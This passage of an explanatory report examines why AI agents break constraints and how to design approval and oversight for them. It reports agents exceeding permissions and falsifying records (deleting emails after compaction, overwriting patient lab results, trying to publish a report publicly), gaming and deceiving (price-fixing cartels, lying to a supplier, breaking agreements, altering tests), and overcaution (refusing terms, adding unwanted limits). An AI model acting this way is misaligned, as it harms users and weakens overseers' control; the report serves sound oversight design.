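One explanation is that agents choose each step without working out its consequences. An agent might choose an $8,000 hall over a $10,000 one, then find that the cheaper hall is out of town and needs $5,000 worth of coaches. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that always choosing the step that looks best can produce a plan arbitrarily worse than the best one. Keeping several candidate plans does not remove the problem if the agent ranks them by the same short-sighted score. Looking one step ahead removes it in some settings.

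In one set of experiments, agents answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a network. Every method did equally well after the researchers forced a correct first step, but all of them failed after a tempting wrong one.

The proof assumes that the score for a step ignores later consequences, which may not hold for a capable model. Such a model might think of the coaches before choosing the hall. The experiments also relied mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate program that wrote a plan in advance raised Llama's average score by 19.9 points but GPT-5's by only 3.6. GPT-5 had less room to improve, since it started at 84.5. The plan closed 33% of the gap to a perfect score for Llama and 23% for GPT-5, so the stronger model still benefited less, but the difference is smaller than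 the point gains suggest.

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) examined when travel plans went wrong. In 27 of 112 failed attempts, a rule-based check found a conflict with the request or with facts the agent had looked up. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value earlier but first got it wrong when writing the final plan.

They then tested when it became too late to avoid the error. They kept the agent's steps up to a certain point, let a model continue from there, and repeated this from later and later points. In 14 of 20 cases, the last chance to satisfy the constraint came partway through the task. In four cases the first step had already made the error unavoidable, and in two the agent could still have avoided it until the end. Correcting the wrong line in the finished plan would therefore often fail, because an earlier choice had already ruled out a good plan. The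 sample is small and the test is noisy. A single run came within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time.

The models also reasoned at the wrong time. At the default setting, all their explicit reasoning came before the first lookup, and 99.2% of the steps that wrote a final plan contained none. Tripling the reasoning allowance brought no consistent gain. The models improved most when told to reread the request before answering, list every requirement and mark each as met or not. Without this final check, PIVOT's scores on the travel tasks fell by an average of 13.3 points.

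An agent can miss the same constraints again when it checks its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 filled 50.8% of the shopping lists correctly without help and 55.8% when it used PIVOT and judged its own plans. With feedback from the benchmark's checking program on which constraints it had broken, but not how to fix them, it reached 98.3%. No real user has a checker that already contains every constraint, but the result suggests that this model could satisfy nearly all of them once an independent check identified those it had missed.

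### Constraints nobody stated

In early 2026 models often missed limits that users took for granted. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks. For example, a request to free up space by deleting old documents implies that the agent should keep active projects and files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks.

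That October, *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 110 ordinary requests in nine simulated workplaces, one of them a logistics firm. In one task, a manager asks for a meeting with an employee about a formal improvement plan. The agent should book the meeting but keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Each model tried each task five times, and an attempt counted as safe if the agent finished without doing harm or stopped to ask.

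GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. The published table of failure counts, where a failure means at least one violation in five attempts, also shows where the broken limits were.

| Where the limit was | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra failed | Claude Fable 5.1 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in the workplace's records | 61 | 21 (34%) | 39 (64%) |
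| Implied by several records together | 23 | 5 (22%) | 13 (57%) |
| A social norm | 26 | 4 (15%) | 17 (65%) |

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, did best where the limits were not written down. In 15 of its 30 failures, it found the relevant restriction and then violated it. In another six, it treated an approval as covering more than it did.

These failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. A task also counts as failed if any of its five attempts was bad, so GPT-6 Astra's risk per attempt could be anywhere from 5.5%, if each failed task had one bad attempt, to 27.3%, if all five were bad. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of their models.

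An agent can also ask for missing information, which no airlift optimiser could do. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. One database task, for instance, was to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick".

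When given all the facts, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice that facts were missing and ask for them, they solved 5% to 39%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, asked for 61% of the missing facts. At that rate, an agent missing four unrelated facts would ask for all of them only 14% of the time.

The test is deliberately harsh, since no agent could guess the missing facts and one unresolved gap was enough to fail the task. It also predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable. The researchers trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. For now, a person who hands over a long task should not assume that an agent has everything it needs just because it asks no questions.

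### Constraints lost in a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. During a long task, the program that runs the agent periodically replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. This usually happens when the window is nearly full, but it can happen much earlier. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compaction after 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for some work and after 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

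Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction replaced the conversation history with a summary, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (about 37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

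Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found nearly the same pattern with seven other models. None broke a workplace rule while the full text was available, but after compaction they broke the rules in 30% of cases. In the five models whose summaries Chen examined most closely, the rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and zero when it kept the rule. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and violations fell with longer ones.

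After compaction, violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models usually refuse such requests without being told to. The quality of the summary mattered more than the model using it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

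Repeated summaries make the loss worse, since each one draws on the last. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two by the tenth. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.5 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.7. Yet scores hardly depended on how often the models summarized. Someone who looked only at the finished program would not have noticed that the rules were gone.

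In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the goal from its own unfinished work, but that work doesn't show which files the user put off limits.

In these real sessions, the summaries kept 81% of all instructions, including descriptions of the product itself, which summaries rarely lose. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' main tests, they kept only 17% of side instructions, but most of those results came from smaller models summarising long conversations about unrelated matters. A current commercial agent probably keeps a share closer to that in the real sessions, but even there the summaries lost more than a third of the prohibitions.

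A summary can add errors as well as lose rules. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that most of the 29 summarising instructions it surveyed ask for decisions and next steps. After compaction, an agent cannot distinguish a plan from an established fact. If the conference agent planned to ask whether the hall had a lift, the summary may record that the hall has one.

Preventing the loss of rules takes little extra text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues stored the constraints in a separate list and added it to every summary, which kept more than 90% of them. Chen did much the same with about 47 extra tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules in the system instructions, which the controlling program did not summarise, were also safe. Repeating a rule once in conversation is less reliable. When the user restated the instruction in the email test, the agent still deleted emails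 in 13 of 100 sessions.

### Constraints broken to reach the goal

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context. In the program-rebuilding tests, the cheating began before the first summary, when all three rules were still in the text.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach its target only by breaking a rule it had been given. Five of them concern logistics, supply chains and industry. In a medical scenario, the agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a trial, but only 30 had laboratory results within the limit. Without evidence, one model labelled the other 25 results "data entry errors" and overwrote them.

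A later version of the study covers 12 models from 2025 and 2026. Grok 4.20 committed serious violations in 62.8% of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Because the sample is small, zero violations across 40 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. GPT-5.5 broke the rules less often when the request insisted on the result (17.5% of runs) than when it only mentioned how much depended on it (25%), but with 40 runs of each kind, that difference could be chance.

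The scenarios made cheating easy and honest success impossible, so these percentages do not predict how often an agent will cheat in real work. They do show that models differ greatly under the same pressure. Many models also rated their own actions as unethical when the researchers asked them afterwards, so ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation.

### Agents running businesses

Running a shop or café tests an agent for longer, though almost all the public evidence comes from one company, Andon Labs, which sets up the experiments and reports the results. In April 2026 it put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity, permits and hiring. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.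 By May it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because Mona had no record of old orders once they dropped out of it. This could explain why Mona bought gloves twice, but not why it bought the tomatoes, which were a mistake the first time. Mona's instructions were also loose (run a profitable café, be friendly, work out the details), so some limits may never have been stated.

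*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still losing money in November. The café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Without a similar café run by a person for comparison, nobody can say how much of this is due to Mona.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports a clearer case of a lost rule. Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, had written a policy on lateness. By the time one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, the policy had dropped out of Luna's working text, and someone had to remind Luna of it before it dismissed the employee.

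In a shorter trial of the newest models, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and rules such as making refunds easy and sending no unsolicited sales messages. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but sold nothing. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so the losses mean little. But GPT-6.2 Astra's caution shows that an agent can also add a limit nobody wanted, much as a planner's parking limit can be set too low.

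Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summary describes a longer test, in which each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its average over five runs. Andon Labs, which designed the test, found that behaviour changed between model versions. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model had given up most of its predecessors' deceptive practices but still fixed prices, and that its messages showed it understood what it was doing. Weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. It also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price.

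That summer Claude Opus 5 made the most money of three models in a contest, ending with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it also broke 11 agreements and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article adds that the models knew they were in a simulation, so they might treat real customers better. But a company would have been wrong to expect Opus 4.8's improved conduct from the next model.

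### Finding the cause in the log

Someone investigating a broken constraint can usually narrow down the cause by searching the agent's log for the constraint itself.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint appears nowhere | Nobody stated it | Add it to the request, or have the agent ask |
| It appears in the request or a lookup, but the plan contradicts it | The agent dropped it while assembling the plan | Check the plan against a list of requirements |
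| It appears early on but not in the latest summary | Compaction removed it | Store it separately and add it to every summary |
| The agent mentions it just before breaking it | The agent broke it to reach the goal | Change the target, or make the action impossible |

When GPT-6 Astra found a restriction and then acted against it, it may have overlooked the restriction or decided to disregard it, and the log can look the same in both cases. An investigator can rerun the task with the restriction repeated immediately before the decision. If the violation disappears, the agent had probably overlooked the restriction.

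### How well the comparison with logistics planners holds

| | Logistics planner | General-purpose agent | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | A fixed list, such as flights per route and day | Almost anything its tools accept | Partly, because no list of constraints can cover every action |
| Where constraints are stored | Formulas and tables that stay put until someone edits them | Messages, records and summaries that change during the task | Yes, but someone must also keep the constraints in the text |
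| Knowledge of unstated norms | None | Broad, but weak on local rules | Mainly for local rules and figures |
| Ability to ask | None, though it can report that no plan is feasible | Can ask at any step, but often guesses | No, this is a new safeguard and still unreliable |
| Ability to act around a limit | Can exploit a gap in its data, but only with the actions on its list | Can alter the records or tests that enforce the limit | No, the limit needs protection from the agent itself |

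The comparison between logistics software and AI agents works best for how constraints are stored. Airlift planning software with a parking limit in its tables applies that limit on day 30 exactly as it did on day 1. An agent can come close to this consistency if its controlling program adds the same list of constraints to every summary.

The comparison with logistics planning is weakest when an agent acts around a limit. An optimiser that lacks a parking limit will overfill the airfield, but once someone enters the limit, the optimiser cannot rewrite it. The agent in the medical trial had the limit and changed the patients' records to get past it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026, and its findings are further evidence that an agent may act outside the setting its designers assumed. Writing constraints down more carefully does not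 prevent this, so some limits have to be permissions that the agent cannot change.

### Do capable agents need to be told?

There is a good argument that the logistics record exaggerates the danger. The airlift planning programs had no general knowledge, so developers had to specify that an airfield can fill up, that crews sleep and that cargo needs a truck at the other end. A current language model has been trained on text about all of this and would probably check for parking space before sending 60 aircraft to one airfield. On this view, the model already includes most of the constraints that developers spent years entering by hand, and each release will be missing fewer of the rest.

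Some of the evidence supports this. GPT-6 Astra respected the social norm in all five attempts on 22 of 26 tasks, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that an earlier model usually failed. Models mostly kept to general safety norms after compaction, because those norms did not depend on the text. An agent also has less reason than an optimiser to push a plan to an extreme, and in theory it is this push that makes an omitted attribute so harmful. That advantage weakens when someone gives the agent a number to reach, as in the clinical trial and the vending contests.

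The argument is weaker for local facts. A model may know that airfield parking is limited without knowing that a particular airfield has four spots, two of which flooded on Tuesday. After compaction, violations rose far more for organisations' own rules than for general safety norms. GPT-6 Astra's most common failure was finding a written rule but not applying it, which better general knowledge will not necessarily fix.

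Inferring most of the constraints may not be enough in a long task either. Suppose a task has 40 real constraints and the agent infers 38. It does far better than a planner that has to be told all 40, but the user does not know which two are missing. In the airfield example, one missing limit made the optimiser's plan worse than an even split.

The argument is therefore right about common sense, so someone briefing a capable agent can leave out that guests need chairs. It is more useful to include what the agent could not know or might lose track of: the $40,000 budget, the speaker's need for wheelchair access, the rule against signing anything, and exactly what each approval covers.

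## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

Even a well-briefed agent will miss some constraints, so whoever runs it has to decide which actions it may take without approval. People asked to approve a long run of actions tend to approve nearly all of them, so it usually works better to have them check only the few that could do lasting harm, instead of every action, and to put firm limits on the rest.

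### Sorting the actions

How much freedom an action deserves depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could cost, and how soon someone would notice a mistake. Reversibility and timing have to go together. A hotel booking with 14 days of free cancellation is reversible only if:

days to notice the error + days to cancel < days of free cancellation

If the organiser reads the list of bookings once a week and cancelling takes two days, a mistaken booking lasts at most nine days and costs nothing, but the same booking is irreversible in practice if the organiser reads the list only once a month.

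For the agent that arranges a conference, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Worst cost | When an error would show | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the programme | Yes | An hour's work | At the next reading | Act alone |
| Reserve rooms with free cancellation | For 14 days | Nothing, if caught in time | At the weekly check | Act, then report |
| Buy name badges | No | $50 | On delivery | Act alone, within a spending limit |
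| Email all the guests | No | Lost privacy or trust | Within hours, or never | Ask first |
| Sign the contract for the hall | No | $10,000 | Perhaps weeks later | Ask first |
| Change its own limits or delete its log | Perhaps | No clear maximum | Perhaps never | Make it impossible |

The last rule is there because agents have altered records and tests to get past a limit.

The organiser can also make some actions easier to undo. They can hold outgoing emails in a queue for an hour and have the agent edit a copy of the guest list. Programmers often use a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools so they cannot damage anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

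The list of actions that need approval may be short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that mainly writes to suppliers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

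### Limits on spending and time

A limit on each payment is not enough, since an agent that may spend $500 at a time can still spend $5,000 in ten payments. A daily limit also caps the loss before anyone notices:

greatest unnoticed loss = daily limit × days between checks

With a limit of $200 a day and a check every Monday, the agent can waste at most $1,400 unnoticed. A weekly limit might have slowed spending by the agent running the Stockholm café. The limit should count money when the agent commits it, because a contract signed in the first week may not produce a bill until the tenth. It should also be set somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as in the bank's settings for a payment card.

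Permissions also need to expire. The organiser might let the agent book hotel rooms without approval until two weeks have passed or it has booked 50, whichever comes first. After that, the agent has to ask again unless someone renews the permission. Without a limit, a permission that made sense in March could still be in force in June, after the budget has changed.

### Who can stop the agent

Someone has to be able to stop the agent whenever it is running, and that person needs a deputy. According to Federal News Network, the Defense Logistics Agency's early bots ran only while an employee was logged in with an access card, so they stopped when the employee removed the card. The agency was planning "unattended" bots with their own digital certificates, which could work all night. Someone would have to be available overnight to withdraw a bot's certificate if it needed to be stopped.

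Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If it has cancelled one hall but not yet booked another, the conference has nowhere to meet. The agent should keep an up-to-date list of unfinished tasks that whoever stops it can easily find. A practice stop would show whether the list is good enough to work from.

Some stops can be automatic. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate program checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. The agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is a sensible point to involve a person, because repeated blocks suggest a problem with the task or the instructions.

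### What people do when an agent keeps asking

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were bad. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, which has little to do with safety.

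A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and in each session Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may already have been faster clickers. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone at work. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would catch only about 41% of them.

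Many people stop giving approvals. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

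Both sets of findings count against requiring a person to approve everything an agent does. The rule uses up people's attention on harmless requests, and many will switch it off if they can. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because it would add friction without necessarily adding safety. But Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions. Most Claude Code users are also programmers, who can test the work before releasing it, while in other fields checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. Still, anyone defending the rule would need evidence that people stay alert through hundreds of requests, and the test with planted commands suggests they do not.

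An automated check can't completely replace human approval. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, and a check that looks for destructive commands may also miss an ordinary email that breaks an organisation's own rule. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

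The 39% rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single step, so approving plans may be a better use of their time. But a plan covers only the steps somebody foresaw. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked it. Nobody reviewing the original plan would have seen that step, so an irreversible action outside an approved plan should need its own approval.

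### Reviewing 1,000 actions or 100

Suppose the conference agent takes 1,000 actions in 90 days, and 100 of them are irreversible. The organiser's employer forbids giving guests' medical details to outside companies, but nobody has told the agent. Twenty of its actions break this rule. In 12, it emails the details to a caterer or a hotel, which nobody can undo. In the other eight, it puts the details in shared folders that outsiders could open but haven't, so someone can still remove them.

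At four minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 actions takes about 67 hours, and reviewing only the irreversible ones takes under seven. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, they miss an average of 3.6 of the 12 irreversible errors with either method. In the extra 60 hours, they catch only reversible errors, spending an average of nearly 11 hours on each, compared with 48 minutes for each irreversible error caught in the shorter review.

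| Review | Hours | Irreversible errors left | Reversible errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| The 100 irreversible actions, 70% caught | 6.7 | 3.6 | 8 |
| All 1,000 actions, 70% caught | 66.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| All 1,000 actions, tired reviewers catch 40% | 66.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| The irreversible actions, with 25 mislabelled as reversible | 5 | 5.7 | 8 |

If reviewing everything tires people so much that they catch only 40% of errors, the long review leaves twice as many irreversible errors as the short one, and slightly more errors in total (12 against 11.6). A drop from 70% to 40% is proportionally smaller than the drop in Anthropic's test. Reviewers' fatigue also depends on how they schedule the work. Eleven actions a day is manageable, but someone who saves them for a weekly session faces about 78 at once, compared with about eight under the short review.

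The short review depends on correct sorting. If *m* is the share of irreversible actions mislabelled as reversible and *c* is the share of violations that reviewers catch, the average number of irreversible errors left is:

12 × [1 − (1 − *m*) × *c*]

If a quarter of the irreversible actions are mislabelled, this comes to 5.7. The formula assumes that violations are no more common among the mislabelled actions than among the others, which may be too optimistic when the agent does the labelling. An agent that doesn't know medical details are sensitive may also label the emails containing them as routine. If six of the 12 violations are among the mislabelled actions, 7.8 irreversible errors remain. If all 12 are, the short review catches none of them, and the long review would have been far better.

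The organiser can reduce this risk by sorting actions by a fixed rule, such as treating every email to an outside address as irreversible. Putting 50 doubtful actions in the irreversible group adds only three hours and 20 minutes. The organiser can also check a random sample of the actions labelled reversible. If 25 of those 925 actions are mislabelled, a sample of 50 has about a three in four chance of including at least one of them.

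The 70% figure also depends on the reviewers knowing the rule. Someone who has never heard of it will approve all 12 emails, however alert they are, so the emails should go to the person responsible for guests' data. Even then, reviewers have only a 1.4% chance (0.7¹²) of catching all 12 violations, if they miss each one independently. So besides a reviewer, the agent needs limits on the damage it can do. The simplest limit here is to give it no access to the medical details.

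### How the Defense Logistics Agency divides the work

Having people review every automated action at the Defense Logistics Agency would be impractical. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in November 2025 that the agency processed about 10,000 automated contract orders a day (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025). If each review took four minutes, reviewing them all would take about 83 people working full time.

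*‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that the agency also had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously by September 2026. That number does not show how much authority the agents have. GovCIO Media's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* describes agents in customer service and IT. Some answer questions about where an order is, which help desk staff would otherwise have to check 24 or 25 systems to answer. A wrong answer can mislead a customer, but it does not commit the agency to a purchase. For its main logistics work, the agency wanted more accurate and deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input.

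The agency also uses scripted bots, which follow a fixed procedure. *Bot boost*, an agency article from March 2026 by Skelton, describes bots that notify suppliers, route referrals, write reports and retrieve proof of delivery. Employees who know the work build the bots. These employees interview the people who do the job, map the process, test each bot under normal and faulty conditions, and document the tests. Across 20 uses, the bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or about 14 minutes a record. Skelton gives no error rate, and the hours saved don't show whether the bots are reliable enough to do more without approval.

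Some of the agency's purchasing software can commit public money without a person. Its rules are in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions* (2026). This software follows fixed rules and is separate from the AI agents, but its limits are a good model for them:

- The software can award contracts only up to the simplified acquisition threshold, the legal ceiling for purchases under simplified procedures. Very small purchases, below the "micro-purchase" threshold, go through a faster process that can make an award after three business days.
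- A supplier's quote can win automatically only if it matches the request exactly. An alternative product, different packaging or even a written remark rules it out.
- People always evaluate and award orders that require a test of the first item or of a production batch.

The ban on remarks is clever because free text might contain a condition the software cannot interpret. The ban limits the software to cases that fit the form its designers planned.

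The rules also show how a constraint can be left out. A supplier that offers to deliver later than requested is still eligible, and the software compares eligible quotes on price alone, apart from a few fixed adjustments. Delivery time is only a tiebreaker, considered after preferences for domestic products and small businesses. A $95 part that arrives in 200 days could therefore beat a $100 part that arrives in 30. Other filters may catch extreme cases, and the saving may be worth the wait for ordinary stock, but it would not be for a part needed to repair a disabled tank.

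Roberts wants fewer automated orders to drop out of the process for a person to fix. That would save work if the orders drop out because of typing errors. But if people are fixing them because the software lacks a constraint, no one would make that correction once the person is removed. The agency would need to record why each order dropped out, as with any override.

*DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Roberts described AI as a decision enabler rather than a decision maker, and said that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy. That description is consistent with agents running autonomously if they mostly answer questions and gather information. The agency's new transformation centre suggests a similarly modest role, with agents working in the background to flag problems for staff (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation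 Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). Roberts's description fits the purchasing software less well, because choosing a supplier is a decision whether or not the program is called AI.

### Recommendations built on false data

Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing Manifest, a tool that compares options for people to choose from, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). Its maker, Tagup, calls it a "logistics decision engine". Manifest gathers supply and maintenance data that can take staff several days to assemble, then produces courses of action with estimated effects on readiness, cost and risk. The command hopes to do this in hours or less.

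According to Tagup's own figures, Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25% and the amount of material handled by 30%, with no loss of readiness. A mistake in such cuts could take a long time to show, because a smaller stock of bandages looks efficient until casualties rise, and by then new supplies may be months away. Ordering less is easy to reverse on paper, but a person who knows the operation plans should still approve any large cut in stock.

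Leaving the choice to a person does not help if the person and the tool rely on the same false data. General Randall Reed's September 2026 warning about manipulated algorithms applies to both the Marine tool and the purchasing software. If an enemy changes the recorded fuel stock at a base, Manifest could recommend a well-reasoned plan to send fuel elsewhere, and an officer who checks the plan against the same records would approve it. Approval is a better safeguard when the reviewer independently checks the fact the plan depends on, such as by phoning the base.

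Lawrence reports that Reed also named scarce data and flawed synthetic data as problems. Reed said that Transportation Command was building a secure, authoritative layer of data. One trusted source would reduce the number of places where false data could get in, but an error in that source would do more damage because every planner would rely on it.

Reed also wants AI to randomise supply routes so that enemies cannot predict them. That could protect convoys, but it would make review harder, because an odd route would no longer be a sign that something was wrong. Reviewers would need to check each route against fixed conditions, such as whether the bridges can bear the load.

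### Does approval defeat the purpose?

Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because his department no longer has the staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let agents work without a person only under conditions that include minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event, arguing that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences.

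Reviewing everything would remove much of the benefit of an agent, but reviewing 100 actions in 90 days takes less than five minutes a day. Waiting for approval can take longer than the reviewing itself. If each approval takes 12 hours to arrive and the agent does nothing in the meantime, 100 approvals add 50 days. The agent can avoid most of this delay by sending its requests in a daily batch and working on something else while it waits. Having a deputy reviewer also helps.

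Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than others. Some of that difference may be because the busiest programmers adopted it first. Even if all of it came from fewer interruptions, requiring a person to approve only a small share of actions should preserve most of the gain.

This reply doesn't work for every task. When an agent has to block a cyberattack within seconds, waiting for approval can be as bad as doing nothing. People then have to decide in advance which actions the agent may take, for how long and on which systems. They might allow it to disconnect a computer for an hour but not to erase it. If the responsible officials can't find limits they would accept, a shortage of reviewers is a poor reason to let the agent act without approval.

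### Widening the agent's authority

People often give an agent more freedom because they have grown used to it. Claude Code's users may have come to use automatic approval more because the agent gave good results, or because the requests bored them. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are better evidence than familiarity that the agent can handle more freedom, but an average success rate is a poor measure of rare, serious errors.

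A safer method is to widen the agent's authority for one kind of action at a time, based on reviewed results. If reviewers find no violations in 100 hotel bookings, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same reasoning as for a planner with a clean replay. If they find none in 300, the upper bound falls to 1%. If reviewers catch only 70% of violations, these bounds rise to about 4.2% and 1.4%. The organiser can test the reviewers by occasionally planting a bad request, as Anthropic did, as long as the request isn't carried out if someone approves it.

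The first extension of the agent's authority should be small. For example, it could be allowed to book rooms costing up to $500 without asking, while someone reviews a random tenth of the bookings afterwards. After one serious violation, the agent should need approval for that kind of action again until someone has found the cause. It should also need approval again when it switches to a new model, because Andon Labs found that good conduct in one version did not carry over to the next.

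It also helps to start an agent on work that people already do, because staff can then judge it against their own recorded error rate rather than perfection. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts says that AI will not do anything the agency isn't already doing.

An agent will never build up a long enough record on rare actions. If it signs ten contracts a year, it would need 30 years to reach 300, and neither the model nor the suppliers would stay the same for that long. A person should keep signing those contracts, which is little work at ten a year.
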